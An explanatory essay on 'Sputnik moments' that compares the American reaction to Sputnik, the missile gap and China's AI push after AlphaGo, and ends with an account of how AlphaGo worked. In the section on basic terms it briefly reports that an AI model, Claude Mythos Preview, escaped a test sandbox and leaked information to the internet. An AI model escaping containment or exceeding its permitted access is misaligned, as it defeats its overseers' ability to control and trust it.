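# Sputnik, AlphaGo and AI: why some demonstrations start technology races

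## What is a "Sputnik moment"?

A "Sputnik moment" is the popular name for an event that makes a country believe a rival has pulled ahead in some technology, and that is said to rouse it to catch up. The name comes from Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union put into orbit on 4 October 1957. Some sixty years later, commentators gave the same name to the victories of AlphaGo, a computer program, over the world's best players of the board game Go. Writers credit Sputnik with starting the American space programme and a wave of spending on schools, and AlphaGo with setting off China's national push in artificial intelligence (AI). It is puzzling that two harmless events, a satellite sending out radio signals and a program playing a game, could have led large states to do so much.

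Sputnik was about the size of a beach ball and weighed 184 pounds (83 kg). PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America* describes its signal as a chirp of three-tenths of a second, then a pause of the same length, repeated until the satellite passed out of range. It could not take pictures or respond to commands from the ground. PBS quotes the historian Daniel Boorstin, who wrote that never before had "so small and so harmless an object" caused such consternation. The rocket that launched it was more dangerous, since a rocket that can lift a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent.

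Go is probably more than 2,500 years old and comes from China. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround the other's stones and enclose more of the board. In an excerpt from his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee notes that the rules fit into nine sentences, while the possible positions outnumber the atoms in the known universe. A computer therefore cannot check every line of play, and for that reason many engineers had thought the game too hard for computers. DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. The program beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and in May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie of China, then 19 and the strongest human player.

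### The basic terms

A **capability demonstration** is a public event that shows a technology can do something many people doubted it could do yet. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 is a clear example. A **capability shock** is a capability demonstration that makes a rival state fear it is behind. The same event can be a shock in one country and only a curiosity in another. Kai-Fu Lee reports that more than 280 million Chinese viewers followed the games, while most Americans barely noticed them.

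The builder's nationality seems to matter at least as much as the achievement. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable AI model, and American investors and officials were alarmed. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) pointed to a model from American researchers that performed about as well, cost less than $50 and drew almost no attention. That figure probably understates the full cost, since nobody builds such a system from scratch for $50, but the difference in attention is still striking.

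An **alarming demonstration** is an event that shows a technology to be dangerous, including to those who build it. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with unusual skill at finding security holes in software. *Claude Mythos*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that the model also escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment for tests) and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but shared a limited version with Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other organisations for defensive security work, under the name Project Glasswing. That decision is an example of **restraint**, which means slowing, limiting or jointly regulating a technology, either alone, as Anthropic did, or by agreement, as in a treaty.

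In a **technology race**, rival states or firms speed up work on a technology because each fears the other will lead. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his own specialty within a year but keeps building it. He reasons that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still develop and end his career.

The last term comes from the study of international relations. A **security dilemma** is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither intends harm. Project Glasswing can illustrate this too. Its purpose is defensive, since its partners use the model to find and repair holes in their own software. But the model can also find holes to attack, and one of the Chinese reactions that ChinaTalk collected was that the project puts China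 at a disadvantage.

### How the phrase spread

From the start, the American press carried the idea that Sputnik proved the United States was lagging. According to *American Heritage*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* gave the October 1957 launch three-line headlines across all eight columns, and *Newsweek* threw away more than 1.3 million printed covers to make room for the satellite. That issue of *Newsweek* included an article called "Why We Are Lagging".

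People have continued to compare new events to Sputnik. In The Conversation, a scholar of the rhetoric of education reform traces the comparison from *A Nation at Risk*, a 1983 report on American schools, to the election of Donald Trump. The scholar argues that many of these supposed Sputnik moments do not live up to the name, and that people often invoke the satellite to create the impression that something important has happened. *The Sputnik Moment*, a column in the New York Sun, calls such moments "periodic alarms" about a foreign menace. The menaces it lists are the Soviets in the 1950s and early 1960s, the Germans and Japanese in the 1970s and 1980s, and then the Chinese and Indians.

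Official use of the term peaked around 2010. On 29 November of that year, Steven Chu, the American energy secretary, gave a talk on clean energy with slides titled *Is the Energy Race our new "Sputnik" Moment?* (Chu, 2010), which compared the energy competition of the time to the satellite of 1957. The U.S. Department of Energy's press release made the claim outright, saying that the success of China and other countries "represents" a new Sputnik moment and calls for a similar mobilisation. Two months later, President Obama told Congress, "This is our generation's Sputnik moment," in a passage the White House (2011) published in advance. HuffPost's *The 'Sputnik Moment' Epidemic* complained that fear was the common trigger of all this talk, and that the fear always led back to China.

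By then the phrase had moved away from its original meaning. Chu and Obama were describing a gradual trend (in wind turbines, high-speed rail and test scores) rather than a single event that everybody heard about at once. At about this time, Roger Launius, a space historian at the Smithsonian, defined the phrase more strictly in Live Science's *What Exactly Is a 'Sputnik Moment'?* as a "trigger mechanism", an event that makes people say collectively that they must do something and so sets a new course. *Sputnik moment meaning*, an entry on a website for learners of English, defines it more loosely, as an idiom for realising that one is under threat and must redouble one's efforts.

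Kai-Fu Lee then reversed the roles, describing China as the country that woke up and an American-owned program as its Sputnik. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2018), a review of his book, dates the awakening to 27 May 2017, the day Ke Jie lost his last game, whereas Lee himself says the "fever" began overnight in March 2016. He also concedes that the excitement did not quite rival the American reaction to Sputnik. Lee has an interest in this story, since he runs a venture fund in Beijing and AI start-ups gain from it, but he also witnessed the events firsthand.

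When DeepSeek released R1, the investor Marc Andreessen called it a Sputnik moment. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* blames the fear behind that remark for a fall of about $1 trillion in American technology stocks. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts the alarm but denies that the release was a turning point. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought the analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek.

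The argument was still going in the summer of 2026. *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026), an article on how Trump could win the AI race, told American readers that today's Sputnik is an AI model trained in China. Chinese state media prefer "DeepSeek moment", though they disagree on how much it differs from "Sputnik moment". Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* explains that the new phrase borrows the logic of the old one. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that "Sputnik moment" justifies Cold War confrontation while China shares its technology with everyone. These official positions are weak evidence of how Chinese planners think, but the articles do show that people in both capitals understand the label as a call to compete.

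### Surprise, lag and cause

People who call something a Sputnik moment usually claim that the event surprised people, revealed a real lag, and caused the response that followed. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Sputnik surprised the American public and many scientists in 1957. Most of the specialists who had come to Washington to coordinate satellite launches expected an American satellite first, and they learned the news at a reception in the Soviet embassy. The government had better information. *Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the CIA had been reporting on the Soviet satellite programme since 1955 and had estimated that a satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957. President Eisenhower expected a launch, but he did not expect people to care so much. The Soviet leadership also misjudged the reaction.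 *Pravda*, the party newspaper, put Sputnik at the top of its front page only after the Soviets saw how Americans responded.

The lag is harder to judge because it depends on what one measures. CSIS holds that the American satellite effort was level with the Soviet one. Eisenhower had chosen the Navy's Vanguard rocket over a more advanced Army programme, knowing this would delay a launch by about a year, because he wanted the satellite to look scientific and peaceful. On that account, the United States came second because of this decision. But the planned American satellite weighed 21.5 pounds, compared with Sputnik's 184, and the Soviet rocket had several times the thrust of American rockets of the day. In a speech that Chu quoted on his slides, Eisenhower said the Soviet Union had more scientists and engineers and was training new ones much faster. CSIS seems right about how soon the United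 States could have launched a satellite, but less clearly right about lifting power or the supply of engineers.

Historians disagree most about what Sputnik caused. CSIS credits the public outcry with creating NASA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency and a large education act. But in Harvard Gazette's *How Sputnik changed U.S. education*, a scholar named Rudolph says school reform had begun in the early 1950s with money from the National Science Foundation. He suspects that a book on Soviet scientific manpower and a Soviet hydrogen bomb test, both from 1955, mattered more than the satellite, though he grants that Sputnik shocked the country into action. Launius likewise told Live Science that the change of course "didn't happen overnight". Saying that an event "caused" a policy can mean that it started the policy, sped it up, or gave an argument to people who already wanted it.

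The AlphaGo story has the same weakness. One magazine introduction to Lee's book says the match with Ke Jie "catalyzed" Beijing's rush into AI, and the central government published a national AI plan less than two months later. That is very little time to write a national strategy, so the timing counts against Ke Jie's defeat as the cause. If the Sputnik moment was instead the match of March 2016, there was enough time, but one has to show that officials were watching and that they changed their minds.

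Any of the three claims can be false while the other two are true. Suppose a ministry has known for years that it trails a rival but has never got the money to catch up. Then the rival shows off its lead on television and the money arrives. The lag was real and the event caused the response, but the people in charge were not surprised. In CSIS's account of Sputnik, the surprise was real and led to the response, but the lag was mostly imaginary. CSIS even suggests keeping the phrase for cases where the United States is secretly ahead, or where a sensational story will make the public overreact in useful ways. Global Times, by contrast, defines a Sputnik moment as the sudden realisation of having fallen behind, which assumes the lag is real. The response can also be missing. Hatcher (2013), in *'America's Sputnik Moments'*, reports the security scholar Sean Kay's view that the United States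 failed to adjust after the attacks of September 2001, the financial crash of 2008 and the Arab Spring, all of which were shocks by any ordinary standard.

### Why the question matters for AI

As the story is usually told, Sputnik and AlphaGo each led a rival state to conclude that it had to have an astonishing new technology too, and to speed up. The two cases are the standard reason to doubt that a "warning shot" would lead governments to limit advanced AI. A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alert people to a larger danger without itself being a catastrophe. Some people who worry about advanced AI think rival governments won't limit it until they share a vivid sense of what it could do to them, and hope that a frightening incident might give them that sense in time.

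How far these cases support the doubter depends on which of the three claims hold up. The doubter's case needs the demonstration to have caused the race. If China's plan was already in the works before AlphaGo won, we can learn little from the games about whether shocks start races. The lag doesn't have to be real, since the fear of one is enough. If the lag in 1957 was imaginary, the lesson is arguably darker, because states can race to close a gap that does not exist. An obvious reply to the doubter is that Sputnik frightened Americans but delighted its builders. It gave Moscow no reason to stop, so it could hardly have given both sides one. An alarming demonstration might give both sides a reason to stop, because its builders would be in danger too.

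Mythos fits both descriptions. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the model's potential for cyberattacks led the White House to set up what amounts to a licensing regime for the most advanced models, and asks whether Beijing would react the same way to a Chinese equivalent. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI, meaning AI that helps build better AI. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that China publicly praised open AI but privately feared this closed American model, which it could not use.

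## How did the United States respond to Sputnik?

In late July 1955 American scientists, with the White House's approval, announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a period of joint research on the Earth from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Within days Soviet scientists said they were preparing one too. American experts scoffed at the Soviet announcement, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017).

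Eisenhower's choice of the Navy's Vanguard kept the satellite separate from military missiles, but the Navy had to build a new rocket although the Army already had a suitable one. On 20 September 1956 a team led by Wernher von Braun, who had designed Germany's wartime V-2 rocket, sent the Army's Jupiter-C to a height of 682 miles. *The Real Sputnik Story* (Begley, 2007) recounts that the engineers had to fill its last stage with sand so that it would not reach orbit by accident. In the Soviet Union, one group under Sergei Korolev built both the missile and the satellite. It had planned a satellite of more than 1,000 kilograms, but fell behind schedule and switched to a much simpler one, which became Sputnik.

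In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of Korolev's R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a warhead from one continent to another. Many Americans doubted the claim. On 4 October an R-7 put Sputnik 1 into orbit, and a few days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the *New York Times* that "only technically ignorant people" could now doubt the missile. The August test was the more dangerous event, but outsiders had only the Soviet government's word for it, whereas anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog named Laika.

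The first American satellite launch failed on live television. The Navy had not planned a full attempt at orbit until the seventh Vanguard test. But with two Sputniks in orbit, the press treated an earlier test, which carried a tiny satellite, as the country's response, and the Navy provided two flatbed trailers for photographers. On 6 December the rocket rose four feet, fell back and exploded. Headline writers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik".

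Eisenhower had asked on 8 October for the Army to get a Jupiter-C ready as well. According to a NASA history, the order did not reach von Braun's arsenal until 8 November, five days after Sputnik 2 launched. On 31 January 1958 the Army's rocket put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit. Vanguard finally succeeded on 17 March.

### Why a satellite implied a missile

Sputnik 1 circled the Earth at about 18,000 miles an hour. A warhead needs somewhat less speed to reach another continent, because it travels only part of the way around before falling back. A rocket that can put a given load into orbit can therefore send a heavier one from Kazakhstan to the United States. Sputnik 1 was light enough for a doubter to argue that its rocket was weak, but Sputnik 2 settled the question. Lifting it took at least 500,000 pounds of thrust, enough to power an ICBM for 5,000 miles, according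 to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a Cornell University Press book on Eisenhower.

But besides thrust, a working weapon needs a warhead that is light enough for the rocket and can survive the heat of reentry, and guidance that brings it down near the target. The Soviets were weaker in these respects than they looked. In Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007), the NASA historian Erik Conway explains that Soviet engineers needed large rockets partly because their warheads were heavy. American engineers had better electronics and could build a warhead less than half the weight, so they could use smaller rockets.

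Senators skipped these steps. Richard Russell of Georgia, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, announced that the Russians beyond doubt had "the ultimate weapon". He was right that the R-7 could reach America, but nobody could tell from a satellite whether the Soviet Union had built more than a handful of the missiles or ever meant to.

Khrushchev also encouraged people to infer that the United States had no ICBM. If it had one, he told the *Times*, it would easily have launched a satellite of its own. The Soviet Union used its missiles to launch satellites, but the United States had chosen to keep its satellite and missile programs separate, so the lateness of its satellite was poor evidence about its missiles.

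### Eisenhower's calm

Eisenhower saw some advantage in the launch. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told him that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn". Sputnik had crossed dozens of borders and no government had protested, which helped to establish that satellites could fly over other countries. The Air Force was already working on a satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union.

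At a press conference the next day, Eisenhower said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He also admitted that he wished the United States were further ahead in missiles, and the newspapers were not reassured. The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October record that he told officials to say, when asked, that they had a good plan and would stick to it. Arthur Larson, who was at the meeting, wondered whether the country should try to win the next great breakthrough, such as a manned satellite or a trip to the Moon. Eisenhower replied that the United States could not possibly try to outdo the Russians in every branch of science. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said he was very worried that American scientists would get into a race to do everything first.

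Eisenhower's confidence came partly from secret flights over the Soviet Union. Since 1956 American U-2 spy planes had been photographing strips of land 125 miles wide from 70,000 feet. The pictures showed a missile programme still in testing, with no preparations to deploy. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, advised Eisenhower to tell the public about the planes. Eisenhower refused because the flights broke international law and he would lose them if he revealed them. According to American Heritage, he also did not want to push the Soviets into spending more by revealing how far behind they were.

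The photographs seem to have settled less than some accounts suggest. The planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and pictures from 1957 could not show how many missiles it would have in 1960. In December 1957 Eisenhower's intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 operational ICBMs by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. He was therefore calmer than his analysts' estimates would suggest. His calm probably rested as much on the American bomber force as on the photographs, since he expected bombers to remain the stronger weapon for some time. He told his cabinet, "We can still destroy Russia."

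In a broadcast on 7 November, Eisenhower named James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his special assistant for science, and he put one official in charge of the competing missile programmes of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He refused to promise a large increase in defence spending, arguing that the country's security depended on a sound economy.

### Where the pressure came from

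Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was entertaining friends at his Texas ranch when he heard about Sputnik, and according to an aide he began planning an inquiry that night. His hearings on the satellite and missile programmes opened on 25 November, the day Eisenhower suffered a mild stroke. Johnson held them in a subcommittee he chaired, which kept the subject out of the hands of Senator Stuart Symington, his likely rival for the 1960 presidential nomination. In January 1958 he told Democratic senators that whoever won the race for outer space would have "total control over the earth".

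On 7 November 1957, a month after Sputnik, the Gaither report warned the National Security Council that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. Eisenhower had appointed the committee in April to study a proposal to spend $40 billion on shelters against nuclear attack, but its report went well beyond that question. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, and the number of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240. Its most urgent measures would have cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years. The committee had not seen the U-2 photographs of the Soviet Union. In December the *Washington Post* published a summary by Chalmers Roberts, who wrote that the report showed a nation "in the gravest danger in its history".

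Military officers were giving similar warnings in public. Wilkinson reports in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* that General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, warned in a speech that the Soviet Union would attack as soon as it had enough missiles to do so with impunity. A Navy captain told reporters that Soviet missiles threatened every American and allied base in Western Europe. He added that bombers from aircraft carriers could strike back, but some newspapers left that out.

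Many of these people stood to gain. The Air Force wanted missiles, the Democrats wanted the White House, and von Braun had spent years asking for permission to launch a satellite. But the historian Yanek Mieczkowski thinks some of the critics really believed in the danger, while others saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable "and they pounced".

### Did the public panic?

In the traditional account, Sputnik caused widespread fear in the United States. The Eisenhower Library still says on its website that Americans "reacted with a great deal of fear" instead of celebrating a scientific feat. In *The Sputnik Challenge*, Robert Divine approved of Eisenhower's policies but faulted him for failing to convince Americans that all was well. Mieczkowski, however, argues that the vast majority of Americans did not panic, and that politicians and journalists produced the crisis.

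The early polls favour Mieczkowski. Many of the figures come from a seminar held in Washington a year after the launch, whose record is International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). Gallup found that only about half of those it asked were surprised by Sputnik, and that 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance. In Minnesota 65 per cent thought that their country could launch a satellite within 30 days. In Baltimore, where newspapers had printed a great deal about satellites, only about 17 per cent had a realistic idea of what one was, much the same proportion as before. The Opinion Research Corporation got these answers when it asked people to compare the two countries:

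| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The United States is at least level with Russia | 46% |
| It is behind but will catch up | 36% |
| It has fallen dangerously behind | 13% |

A survey by Claude Robinson, which may be the same one, found that 95 per cent had heard of Sputnik and 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought.

Other numbers look more alarming. American Heritage cites Gallup's finding that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles. By early 1958 more than a third thought that Soviet rockets could wipe out most American cities within hours, and one in three expected a third world war by the early 1960s. The first finding fits the table, where 49 per cent put the United States behind, but people can believe that their country is behind without being frightened. The later answers are harder to dismiss, though they came after Johnson's hearings, the leak of the Gaither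 report and months of frightening headlines, so they are weak evidence of the satellite's own effect. It would also help to know how many people had expected a world war before October 1957.

Eisenhower's popularity fell from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November. But that autumn he also sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school integration, and the economy was weakening. Robinson concluded that the drop had come in the summer and that Sputnik had not deepened it.

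Donald Michael, a social psychologist at the 1958 seminar, suggested how a crisis could arise while the public was mostly calm. He said officials and journalists both assumed that ordinary people were much more upset than they were. Officials judged the public mood by the amount of news coverage, then made worried statements that produced more coverage. If there was any trauma, he said, it was in Washington. Even Eisenhower seems to have believed in the panic. On 7 November he told the National Security Council that he had received information that day that "fear had pervaded the population". Some of the fear was real by 1958, but it took hold among politicians and editors first. A capability shock apparently needs to alarm only a few thousand people, if those people write budgets and headlines.

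### The missile gap

The longest-lasting effect of that alarm was the **missile gap**, the mistaken American belief from 1957 to 1961 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes it as a comparison between the ICBMs that the United States planned to build and an erroneous estimate of those that the Soviets would have. Eisenhower's critics relied on this comparison.

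US intelligence agencies made their highest estimate of the Soviet missile force in December 1957, soon after Sputnik, when they predicted 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961. They described the Soviet programme as having extremely high priority and possibly being a crash effort. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had begun mass production of missiles. CIA analysts accepted this claim as fact that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA.

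The tests told a different story. In November 1958 a panel of American missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more test flights by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959 it counted only 15. The experts concluded that the Soviet pace was "deliberate", and the agencies lowered their forecasts. They also began to count launchers, since a missile without one cannot be fired. Parkinson and Potter set the forecasts of February 1960 beside the numbers that analysts later established:

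| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Most agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even the reduced forecast of 140 launchers for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, if one counts only the R-7 pads at Plesetsk in northern Russia. RussianSpaceWeb's *Site 43 for Soyuz rockets in Plesetsk* gives four pads there, and six if one adds two at the Tyuratam test range. Both counts are far below the forecast.

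The lower forecast made the political dispute worse. In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. To senators who had heard his predecessor speak of a possible three-to-one Soviet lead, this sounded like changing the method to suit the budget. On 29 January they questioned Dulles until late in the afternoon. The Air Force believed that the Soviets were aiming for decisive superiority, not just enough missiles to deter an attack, and that the agencies were missing sites nobody had photographed.

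A review that spring examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that building a force of 500 missiles would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, possibly 500,000, but nobody could find any sign of them. On 1 May the Soviets shot down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, sent to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union stopped. Parkinson and Potter blame the missile-gap controversy for that flight and think its pictures might have helped settle the argument.

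By August 1960 the CIA and the military services openly disagreed about how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. The CIA preferred a forecast of 400. The Air Force, which ran the American ICBMs, forecast 700, and the Army and Navy forecast 200. The estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

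John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that autumn on the claim that Eisenhower had let the country fall behind. *Of myths and missiles*, by Day, cites a letter by Dulles showing that Kennedy had received an intelligence briefing on 23 July that covered Soviet missiles. This disproves the common story that he knew nothing until he took office. But he may not have known that the missile gap was a myth, because the CIA was still forecasting 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for the following summer. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department.

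Better evidence arrived gradually. In August 1960 an American satellite returned its first usable film of the Soviet Union, and a later flight that December photographed a missile site. In October 1960 a new type of Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed or injured hundreds of people. Analysts slowly worked out what had happened and realised that the Soviets were already developing a replacement for the R-7. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax and said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a huge programme that was almost nonexistent. In September the agencies' new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the current figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again and held out for about 50, but both figures were still too high.

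The main reason for the error was the R-7, the rocket that had launched Sputnik. It was good for launching satellites but clumsy as a weapon, because crews could not keep its supercooled fuel in the missile for long and it needed huge launch pads with their own railway lines. In about 1958 the Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile. American analysts saw the R-7 tests continue and took this as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely.

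In a draft briefing of February 1961, preserved with CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates, wrote that his staff would have preferred to give no figures for missile deployment because the evidence was too thin. They felt they had to give them because the weapon was so important. In the accompanying paper, the CIA official Howard Stoertz argued that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, because the Soviet launches of 1957 had influenced analysts, legislators and the public. His position gave him reason to spread the blame, but the dates support him. The forecast of 500 missiles came two months after Sputnik, and the forecasts fell as time passed.

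### What Sputnik caused and what it hurried

The defence budget rose by about $2 billion as a result of Sputnik, the Gaither report and the talk of a missile gap. This was less than half the upper end of the yearly range the Gaither committee wanted, and about 4 per cent of American military spending in 1960. The large growth in missile spending had come earlier, from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. All the main missile types (Atlas, Titan, Thor, Jupiter and the submarine-launched Polaris) were under development before Sputnik flew.

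| Programme | Before October 1957 | What followed | Without Sputnik? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard satellite | Under way, with launch due in 1958 | Orbit on 17 March 1958 | Yes, with less haste |
| Explorer 1 | Rocket ready, permission refused | Orbit on 31 January 1958 | Probably not then |
| Long-range missiles | $1.4 billion in 1957 | Part of a $2 billion rise in the defence budget | Yes, somewhat smaller |
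| National Defense Education Act | Officials planning aid for science teaching | Law on 2 September 1958 | Perhaps, but smaller or later |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | No such agency | In charge of military space work by February 1958 | Doubtful |
| NASA | An aeronautics committee dating from 1915 | Law on 29 July 1958, opened 1 October | Doubtful in that form |
| Apollo | No Moon programme | Kennedy's decision of May 1961 | Very unlikely |

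The last column is a judgement, and the education act is the hardest to judge. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided to turn to mathematics and science before the launch. Their earlier bills to build classrooms had failed because of amendments on desegregation, and Little Rock had made another attempt hopeless. The science plan avoided that obstacle, and Sputnik was in orbit by the time Folsom took it to the cabinet. The administration proposed to spend $1.6 billion over four years, including 10,000 scholarships a year. After the House replaced the scholarships with student loans, members of Congress who wanted to be seen catching up with the Russians passed the bill easily. The idea came before Sputnik, but the satellite helped to get the bill through a Congress that had blocked federal aid to schools for years. By then, Eisenhower's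 main worry was that Congress would go too far.

US spending on basic research rose from 0.12 per cent of gross national product in 1953 to 0.38 per cent in 1968, according to American Heritage's *The Horror of Sputnik* (2007). This rise is often used as proof of a wider boom in science, but the comparison cannot show how much of it came from Sputnik, because the period begins four years before the launch and covers three presidents.

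ARPA and NASA can more reasonably be called products of the shock. Neil McElroy, the new defence secretary, gave ARPA all military space work so that the services would stop competing over it, one of the complaints that Sputnik had made urgent. Eisenhower at first wanted to leave all space activity in the Defense Department. "I'd rather have a good Redstone than hit the moon," he told Republican leaders in February 1958, referring to the Army's missile. Several senators were proposing agencies of their own, and Killian and the other science advisers wanted a civilian body. Eisenhower changed his mind within a month. NASA took over the staff and laboratories of the old aeronautics committee, so much of it already existed, but the decision to have a civilian space agency came out of those few months of pressure.

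The United States committed to the Apollo Moon landing only after a second shock. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, and on 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Congress had given NASA about $0.5 billion for fiscal year 1960 and just under $1 billion for 1961, Eisenhower's last budget. It then gave about $1.8 billion for 1962, $3.7 billion for 1963 and $5.1 billion for 1964. The budget had been growing quickly before Gagarin flew, as one would expect of a new agency, but it roughly doubled again in both 1962 and 1963, when it was already large.

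Begley writes that without Sputnik there would have been no Apollo. She is probably right, because Sputnik turned spaceflight into a contest for prestige and led the country to create an agency that could run such a project. But Sputnik was not enough by itself. Six days after the launch, Larson raised the idea of going to the Moon, and Eisenhower turned it down. The United States committed to a Moon landing only after another Soviet first, under a president who faced the same rival and much the same evidence but had campaigned on the charge that the country was falling behind.

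The historian Walter McDougall, whom Begley quotes, thinks that the country would have been better off without the rush. He says that Apollo was a great success in the short run, but that a slower programme of cheaper rockets and a lasting Moon base would have achieved more in the long run. Nobody can test that claim directly, but there is some support for it in NASA's budget, which peaked in the mid-1960s and was already falling when the first astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969.

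## How did China respond to AlphaGo?

When Sputnik launched, American officials already had missiles in development and were planning federal money for science teaching. Similarly, Chinese officials had begun writing AI into their industrial plans the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Writers who call AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment usually mean that its victories caused this plan.

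### Three matches

Fan Hui, the European champion, who was born in China and lived in France, was the first professional to lose to AlphaGo. In October 2015 he lost all five formal games behind closed doors at DeepMind's London office. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, along with a paper in *Nature*. No program had beaten a professional before on a full-size board without a head start. But the best Asian players ranked far above Fan, and Lee Sedol, who had agreed to play AlphaGo next, predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

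AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Lee won only the fourth game.

In May 2017 DeepMind took a stronger version of AlphaGo to Wuzhen, in eastern China, to play Ke Jie. Before the match Ke wrote a letter saying that "the future belongs to AI", according to Quartz. He lost 3–0. The South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* describes the result as a symbol of Western innovation beating China at its own game.

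Few people in China saw the Wuzhen match live, because the authorities blocked the video at the last minute. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) treats this as Beijing's usual way of dealing with a humiliation. The authorities may also have blocked it because the host was Google, most of whose services were already blocked in China. The Seoul match had a huge Chinese audience, so it is more likely to have caused a national awakening, although Kai-Fu Lee recalls an outpouring of sympathy when Ke Jie wiped away tears during play in Wuzhen.

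The Fan Hui match showed specialists most of what they needed to know about the technology, but there is little sign that any government acted on it. Politicians reacted only when AlphaGo beat a famous player on television.

### How AlphaGo worked

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by examining huge numbers of positions and scoring them with rules that chess masters had helped write. Neither part of this method works well in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, against about 35 in chess, so there are too many lines of play to check. Scoring rules are also hard to write, because a stone's worth may depend on groups far across the board and may become clear only a hundred moves later. Strong players rely on a feel for the board that they cannot fully explain.

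DeepMind's engineers replaced the handwritten rules with neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. They trained AlphaGo in three steps:

1. They trained a "policy network" on some 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could often predict the move that the human had made.
2. They had this network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favour the choices that led to wins. This is called reinforcement learning.
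3. They used positions from such self-play games to train a "value network", which looks at a position and estimates the chance of winning from it.

During a game, AlphaGo combined the two networks with a search through possible continuations. At each step of the search, it picked the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of the continuations tried after that move, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the policy network gave the move and *N* is the number of times the search had tried it. The search therefore began with moves a strong human might play, and moved on to others if the results were poor. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

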